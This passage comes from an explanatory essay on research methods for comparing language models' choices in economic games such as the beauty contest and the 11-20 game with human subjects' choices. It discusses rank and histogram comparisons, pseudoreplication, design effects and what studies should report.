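The type vectors did well considering that they used no human choices from the game they were predicting. The result is weaker evidence that they capture differences between individuals, because a low average error can come from predicting the middle of the distribution well. If people's choices followed a bell curve, guessing the median choice for everyone would produce an error about 71% as large as copying a random person. On the table's scale, that is 1.43 × 0.71 ≈ 1.01, slightly better than the type vectors, even though this guess treats everyone as identical. Real choices in these games have several peaks, so the true figure could be quite different, and calculating the median requires human data from the missing game.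 The correlation between predicted and actual choices within each game would be a better sign that the types capture how individuals differ.

The 1.11 also makes the fit look somewhat better than it is, because for each game it uses the number of traits that predicted best. Jackson and colleagues warn that a good fit doesn't show that a trait means the same thing inside the model as it does for people. The traits also aren't levels of reasoning. A higher score for strategic sophistication lowered GPT-4.1's guesses in the beauty contest, as expected, but a lower guess doesn't show that the model took another step of reasoning.

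### A better histogram with worse predictions

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from people's choices in earlier experiments. One model read the record of a person's choices and scored it from 0 to 10 on features such as depth of strategic reasoning. Another model received one or more of these scores, with the evidence for them, and played a new game. They used 1,480 variants of the 11-20 game, with different ranges, bonuses and rules. They built the profiles from 596 variants and tested the profiles on the other 884, which different people had played.

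Each set of simulated answers was scored from 0 to 100, where 0 means the answers were as far from the human histogram as random choice and 100 means they were as close as another human sample would be. Without a profile, GPT-5-mini scored 12. The best of three ready-made persona collections raised this to 37, and a profile with only one feature, sensitivity to payoffs, raised it to 74. Including all seven features gave 71, so more detail did not clearly help.

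In the new variants, describing how many steps of reasoning a person seemed to take, the feature closest to a level, reduced the distance from the human histogram by only about a third, while describing sensitivity to payoffs reduced it by about 60%. This doesn't prove that people's levels matter less, because it is hard to infer someone's level from a single request, and the model may also be better at using a description of payoffs than a description of reasoning.

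The improvement also disappeared when Na and colleagues scored the answers separately for each variant. The model then did better without a profile than with the payoff feature or all seven features. The main score pools answers from all variants with the same kind of bonus rule, so errors in individual variants can cancel out. If people ask for the highest amount in one variant and the lowest in another, a simulation that does the reverse gets both variants completely wrong but matches the pooled histogram perfectly. The profiles had made the overall mix of requests more human, but not the responses to particular rules.

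Unlike Jackson and colleagues, Na and colleagues did not test whether a profile predicts the same person's later choices. Nearly everyone in the 11-20 data made only one request, so each profile describes a kind of answer rather than a person who could be followed across games. They did test whether profiles from one kind of game helped simulate another. In public goods games, the model scored −1 without a profile and −68 with the payoff feature from the 11-20 game, much worse than the benchmark. Profiles from the public goods and bargaining games, which drew on many choices per person, improved the simulated 11-20 histogram.

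## How should one model be compared with a pool of human subjects?

Suppose a language model guesses 22 in all 100 fresh sessions of a beauty contest where the target is two thirds of the average guess. The table compares its guesses with those of 100 people. The human numbers are invented, but their average of 37 is close to that of Nagel's subjects.

| Guess | Level | People | Draws from the model |
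| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 67 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 33 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 22 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 |

If each sample counts as a separate player, the model is a population that is 100% level 2, which no human group resembles. Counted as one player, it is an ordinary level-2 reasoner that made the same guess as 20 of the 100 people. Any of those 20 might also have answered 22 every time if a researcher could have asked her 100 times without her remembering the earlier rounds.

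A researcher could call the model "more sophisticated than people" on either reading, but the meaning would differ. If the model is one player, the claim means that it guessed lower than 70 of the people, the same as 20 and higher than 10. If the model is a population, the claim means that its mean level is 2.0, compared with 1.1 for the people. That population still has nobody at level 4, the highest level among the people, where a tenth of them are.

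The same problem arises when language models take personality tests. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) asks whether GPT-4 is an individual whose answers vary a little or a population from which each prompt draws one member, and notes that some earlier studies assumed the first and others the second.

### Three comparisons and what each can answer

| Comparison | From the model | From people | Question |
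| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank | its typical choice | one choice from each person | Where would the model stand among people? |
| Histogram | many draws | one choice from each person | Could the draws replace a sample of people? |
| Repetition | many draws | many choices by the same person | Is the model more consistent than a person? |

Ranking a model against people requires the whole human distribution, because the average alone can mislead. In the invented group, a guess of 36 is below the average of 37, yet 60 of the 100 people guessed lower. A rank also describes only the choice, not the reasoning behind it. In the beauty contest, a model that recalls 22 from a textbook gets the same rank as a person who worked it out. Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that researchers can't interpret a difference between human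 and model scores until they have shown that the test measures the same thing in both.

The histogram comparison sets variation within one model against variation that is largely between people. Suppose each person's guesses would vary around her own average with a variance of 50, and these averages vary between people with a variance of 150. One guess from each person then gives a variance of 200, or a standard deviation of 14.1. A language model whose guesses varied exactly as much as a single person's would have a variance of 50, or a standard deviation of 7.1, so it would look half as varied as the group of people.

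*Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) doubts that the variation from temperature is a good enough stand-in for differences between people. In experiments on how people interpret language, some participants are consistently literal and others consistently look for what the speaker implied. Independent draws from one prompt have no such consistency.

The histogram is still the right comparison when draws are meant to stand in for human subjects, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Teo. The histogram also matters when one system advises millions of people, since its tendencies reach all of them.

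The repetition comparison requires people who made the same choice several times, but in most experiments they choose only once. One exception is the experiment by Goeree and colleagues, in which 72 students each played the ordinary 11-20 game three times. However, people remember their earlier choices and may repeat or avoid them, while a model in a fresh session has no memory of its earlier choices, so memory alone could explain a difference in consistency. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) uses this kind of design for personality questionnaires. It counts each model as one subject and compares how stable the scores of models and people are when they retake the same test.

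Comparing individual people with each other also shows how much two subjects normally differ. In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), two people's judgments correlated at between 0.36 and 0.65, and many of the simulated participants agreed with individual people to a similar degree. GPT-4o's agreement with the human group was higher, at 0.74 to 0.76, but a group is easier to match than any of its members because averaging removes much of the individual variation that makes two people's answers differ. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o is more humanlike than a person.

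### A Turing test with one choice at a time

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared two OpenAI models with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games online. The games included bargaining, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma, but not the beauty contest. Each model played every role in 30 separate sessions.

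Their test picks one of the model's choices and one person's choice at random and compares how common each is among people. The model wins if its choice is the more common one. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of sessions and people in 45.1%, so defection was the more common human choice. GPT-4 won only when it defected and the person cooperated, in 0.0833 × 0.4512 = 3.8% of pairs. It lost when it cooperated and the person defected, in 50.3% of pairs, and the rest were ties.

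Averaged over eight roles, GPT-4 did better than a randomly chosen person.

| Player | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 23.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0 | 24.7 | 45.3 |
| Another person | 39.5 | 21.1 | 39.5 |

This result supports the claim that a single choice by GPT-4 would usually not stand out among people's choices. It doesn't show that GPT-4's draws are distributed like people's choices, because the test scores typical choices higher. In the invented beauty contest, a model that always guessed 33 would win against 40% of people and tie with the other 60%, even though a real group that all guessed 33 would be very odd. The model that always guesses 22 would lose to 60% of people, and so would each of the 20 people who guessed 22.

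Mei and colleagues note that if the judge also knew how the model usually plays, a model that always made the most common human choice would lose every time, because its lack of variety would identify it. They add that the human variation in their data is between subjects and the model's is within one subject, so a difference between the two distributions is "not informative". They suggest that a model's draws may vary about as much as one person's answers would if she were asked repeatedly, but they couldn't test this because most people in the data made each choice once.

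They also ranked the models on a personality questionnaire that 19,719 people had taken. GPT-4 scored higher than 62.7% of people on conscientiousness. On openness, GPT-4 scored higher than 37.9% of people, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than only 5.0%. These percentiles treat each model as one individual and don't depend on how much its answers vary from session to session, as long as its typical score is stable.

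In the University of Michigan's announcement of the study, Wadley described ChatGPT's personalities and preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution". The model's histograms are narrower, but almost any one person's would be too. The announcement gives this narrowness as a reason for care in product design, policymaking and education. The histogram is what matters there, because a researcher might want the model to represent many people.

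### Averages below the human average

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) applied a different design to the beauty contest, giving five models from 2024 the settings of 16 published experiments and collecting 50 answers for each. Each prompt described the opponents and told the model that it belonged to the same group and had the same skills and education. The study compared the model's average with the human average wherever the original paper reported one. The table shows the three versions with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average.

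| Group in the prompt | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates from various faculties | 36.73 | 17.76 | 21.16 | 9.82 | 35.68 |
| First-year economics students | 29.31 | 22.78 | 23.70 | 13.50 | 41.82 |
| Audience at game theory conferences | 18.98 | 7.40 | 5.90 | 2.74 | 37.76 |

Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that four of the five models, including GPT-4o mini but not Llama, are more sophisticated than people. Those four models' averages were indeed lower than the human averages under these prompts. But "people" covers groups whose averages range from 19 to 37. GPT-4o averaged 21.16, well below the undergraduates it was compared with but above the game theorists.

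The prompts also make "more sophisticated" hard to interpret. If a model has to answer as a member of a group of undergraduates and guesses much lower than undergraduates do, it may have reasoned more deeply than they did, or it may just be bad at imitating them.

Alekseenko and colleagues say that the models tend to overestimate their opponents, but three of the four models show no sign of this in this version. First-year economics students average 29.31, so the best response was to guess about 19. The three models averaged between 22 and 24, which is lower than the students' average but too high to be a best response.

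An average may not describe the model's typical choice. For the game theory audience, Gemini's guesses had an average of 2.74 and a standard deviation of 11.22. Since no guess can be below 0, most of them must have been at or near 0, with a few much higher. For example, 47 guesses of 0 and three of about 46 would give the same average and nearly the same standard deviation. The median would be better for ranking Gemini among people.

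GPT-4o's answers in the first row had a standard deviation of 4.67, so the standard error of their average is 4.67 / √50 = 0.66. Dividing the gap of −15.57 by 0.66 gives the t-statistic of about −23.6 that Alekseenko and colleagues report. This calculation treats the human average as if it were known exactly. With 5,000 draws instead of 50, the same gap would give a t-statistic of about −236 without any more information about people.

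Nagel had 67 subjects in this game. If their guesses had a standard deviation of 20 (an assumed figure), the human average has a standard error of 20 / √67 = 2.44. Including this error shrinks the t-statistic to −6.2, and 5,000 draws from GPT-4o would only move it to −6.4. The difference between GPT-4o and the students is still clear, but the number of students now limits the precision of the estimate, as it should.

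The size of the gap also depends on the unit. It is 3.3 times GPT-4o's own standard deviation but only 0.8 times the assumed human one, a gap that many individual people would exceed. A lower temperature usually shrinks the model's standard deviation, which would increase the first figure even if the average stayed the same. Alekseenko and colleagues used each provider's default temperature, which differed between models (0.7 for Llama, 1 for GPT-4o).

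### What does the sample size count?

Fifty draws from GPT-4o put its average in Nagel's game between about 19.9 and 22.5 with 95% confidence. More draws would narrow this range, but the estimate would still apply only to GPT-4o under this prompt and these settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average had a similar margin of about 1.8 either way. But in a version with 24 players, Claude averaged 6.74 when told that the group had scored high on a test of reflective thinking, and 41.94 when told that the group had scored low. Claude should respond to this change of wording because it is relevant to the game, but no number of draws with one wording could have predicted the average with the other.

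Many researchers nevertheless describe their draws as participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which fits models of feelings and choices about gains and losses, had 60 "LLM-participants" per model in an earlier data set. It resampled these participants and their trials to judge whether its main experiment had enough participants and trials. The earlier data came from a different wording of the prompts, and resampling them can show only how precise the results are for that wording. The check therefore assumed, without testing, that the estimates would vary in the same way under the new wording.

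According to Lin, analysing a model's answers as though they came from independent participants is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things. If one person reads 40 sentences in an experiment, the researcher has 40 observations but only one reader, and can't use them to estimate how much readers differ. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) makes the same criticism and warns that the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow.

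Draws from fresh sessions are independent as long as the prompt, model version and settings stay the same. If a researcher wants to know how often GPT-4o guesses 22 in response to one prompt, 480 draws are 480 independent observations, and the ordinary standard error is correct. *From Prompts to Constructs* accepts that such draws may be independent in this conditional sense. Lin's scheme also treats the session as the independent unit when a study repeats one test to see how stable the answers are.

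The reply is right for a claim about one distribution, but the objection is right for any broader claim, such as "GPT-4o reasons more deeply than students". That sentence mentions no prompt, so readers will take it to hold for other reasonable ways of describing the game. For that claim, it matters that draws from one prompt all share the same description.

### How much are 480 draws worth?

Suppose a researcher writes 12 versions of a prompt and collects 40 draws from each. Every answer is then the sum of three parts:

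answer = overall average + effect of the prompt + variation of the draw

Write rho for the share of the total variance that comes from the prompts. It is also the correlation between two draws from the same, randomly chosen prompt. With m prompts and n draws from each, the variance of the overall average is

prompt variance / m + draw variance / (m · n) = [total variance / (m · n)] · [1 + rho(n − 1)]

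The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which the variance exceeds that of m · n independent answers. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) take it from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If rho is 0.5, the design effect for 40 draws per prompt is 1 + 0.5 × 39 = 20.5, so the 480 draws count as 480 / 20.5 ≈ 23 independent ones.

| Prompts | Draws per prompt | Total draws | Design effect | Equivalent independent draws |
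| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 20.5 | 23 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 500.5 | 24 |
| 120 | 4 | 480 | 2.5 | 192 |

With 12 prompts and this rho, the equivalent number can never exceed 12 / 0.5 = 24. Going from 40 to 1,000 draws per prompt therefore barely raises it, while spreading the original 480 draws over 120 prompts makes it eight times as large.

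In Foster's matching pennies experiment, which used 12 prompt variants and 40 draws per variant for the open-weight models, Gemma chose the first-listed action in every draw when the game was symmetrical. All of the variation came from the prompts, so rho was 1, its maximum, and each set of 480 draws gave only as much information as 12 independent draws. Sampling at a temperature of zero also makes rho 1, because a model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt has no variation within prompts.

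The weight of 23 applies when the 12 prompts stand for all the prompts that the researcher might have written. If she cares only about the average over these 12, the prompts add no uncertainty and only the variation of the draws remains. The 480 draws then give as precise an average as 960 independent draws would if each came from one of the 12 prompts at random. So the same data can be worth 23 draws or 960, depending on the claim. (Even 23 may be generous, since one researcher's 12 prompts are probably more alike than prompts by 12 different people would be.)

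In some studies the correction is much larger. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats each prompt, together with its paraphrases and all the text generated from it, as one unit. It reports that, for one measurement, counting every output separately would inflate the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 60 economics exam problems to 38 models, with and without an irrelevant passage, and scored 45,402 answers. The passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points after allowing for similarity between answers from the same model or to the same problem. Treating all the answers as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.5 points. The 12-point drop is clear either way, but a 2-point drop would have looked firmly established with the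 smaller standard error and like noise with the larger one.

Didenko and colleagues also cite a calculation in which increasing the repeats of each question from 1 to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. In their own benchmark of cultural values, changing the role, topic or language could move a model's score by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same. That stability supports comparisons between models, such as whether o1 reasons more deeply than GPT-4. It doesn't help with comparisons against people, who usually answered only one version of the instructions, because a shift that affects all models equally still moves them relative to the human group.

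A claim about language models in general needs a sample of models as well. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptions of those models only. Didenko and colleagues report that with 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time. The result from Alekseenko and colleagues that four out of five models guessed lower than people therefore describes only the models they chose. Researchers can measure how much models differ by giving several models the same items repeatedly. *Machine individuality* (2026) did this with word ratings and attributed 16.9% of the variance to model-specific responses to particular words, separately from each model's general rating tendencies and from variation between repeats.

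### What should a study report?

Above all, a study should state its target, meaning the distribution, model or group of models that its conclusion is about. The target determines which standard error is correct and which human data belong in the comparison. It can be as narrow as "GPT-4o's answers to this prompt at a temperature of 1", as long as the abstract doesn't generalize the conclusion to all language models.

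Readers also need the raw histogram for each prompt, because tau and the average guess can hide the distribution of the draws. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tau of 2.87, for example, probably came from draws that were nearly all the same number. Results by prompt also let readers estimate rho and show patterns such as Gemma's tendency to choose the first option. Lin asks researchers to publish the number of prompts or other clusters, the correlation within them, the exact prompts, and the raw answers.

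Every report should state the temperature, because it changes the spread of answers and can change the estimated level. It should also give the model version and the date, since companies update models without announcing it. Researchers still need to repeat a prompt when the temperature is zero. Didenko and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at zero produced 80 different texts, because the way a server groups requests can affect the calculation.

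A report should give the full distribution of the human subjects' choices and the number of subjects, or at least the standard error of their average. It should also say who the subjects were. Undergraduates averaged 36.73 and game theorists averaged 18.98. Both averages are "human performance", and a model at 22 falls between them.

Finally, the study should give its estimates under more than one reading. For the model that always guesses 22, that takes three lines.

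| Reading | Estimate | Compared with the 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One noisy player | level 2, no visible noise | lower guess than 70, same as 20, higher than 10 |
| Population of levels | 100% at level 2, mean level 2.0 | 20% of people at level 2, mean level 1.1 |
| Mixed strategy | 22 with probability 1 | no level to compare |

In all three rows, the draws would perform the same against people, because their performance depends only on the answers and not on what produced them. Two thirds of the group's average of 37 is 24.7, and 22 is the closest guess in the group.
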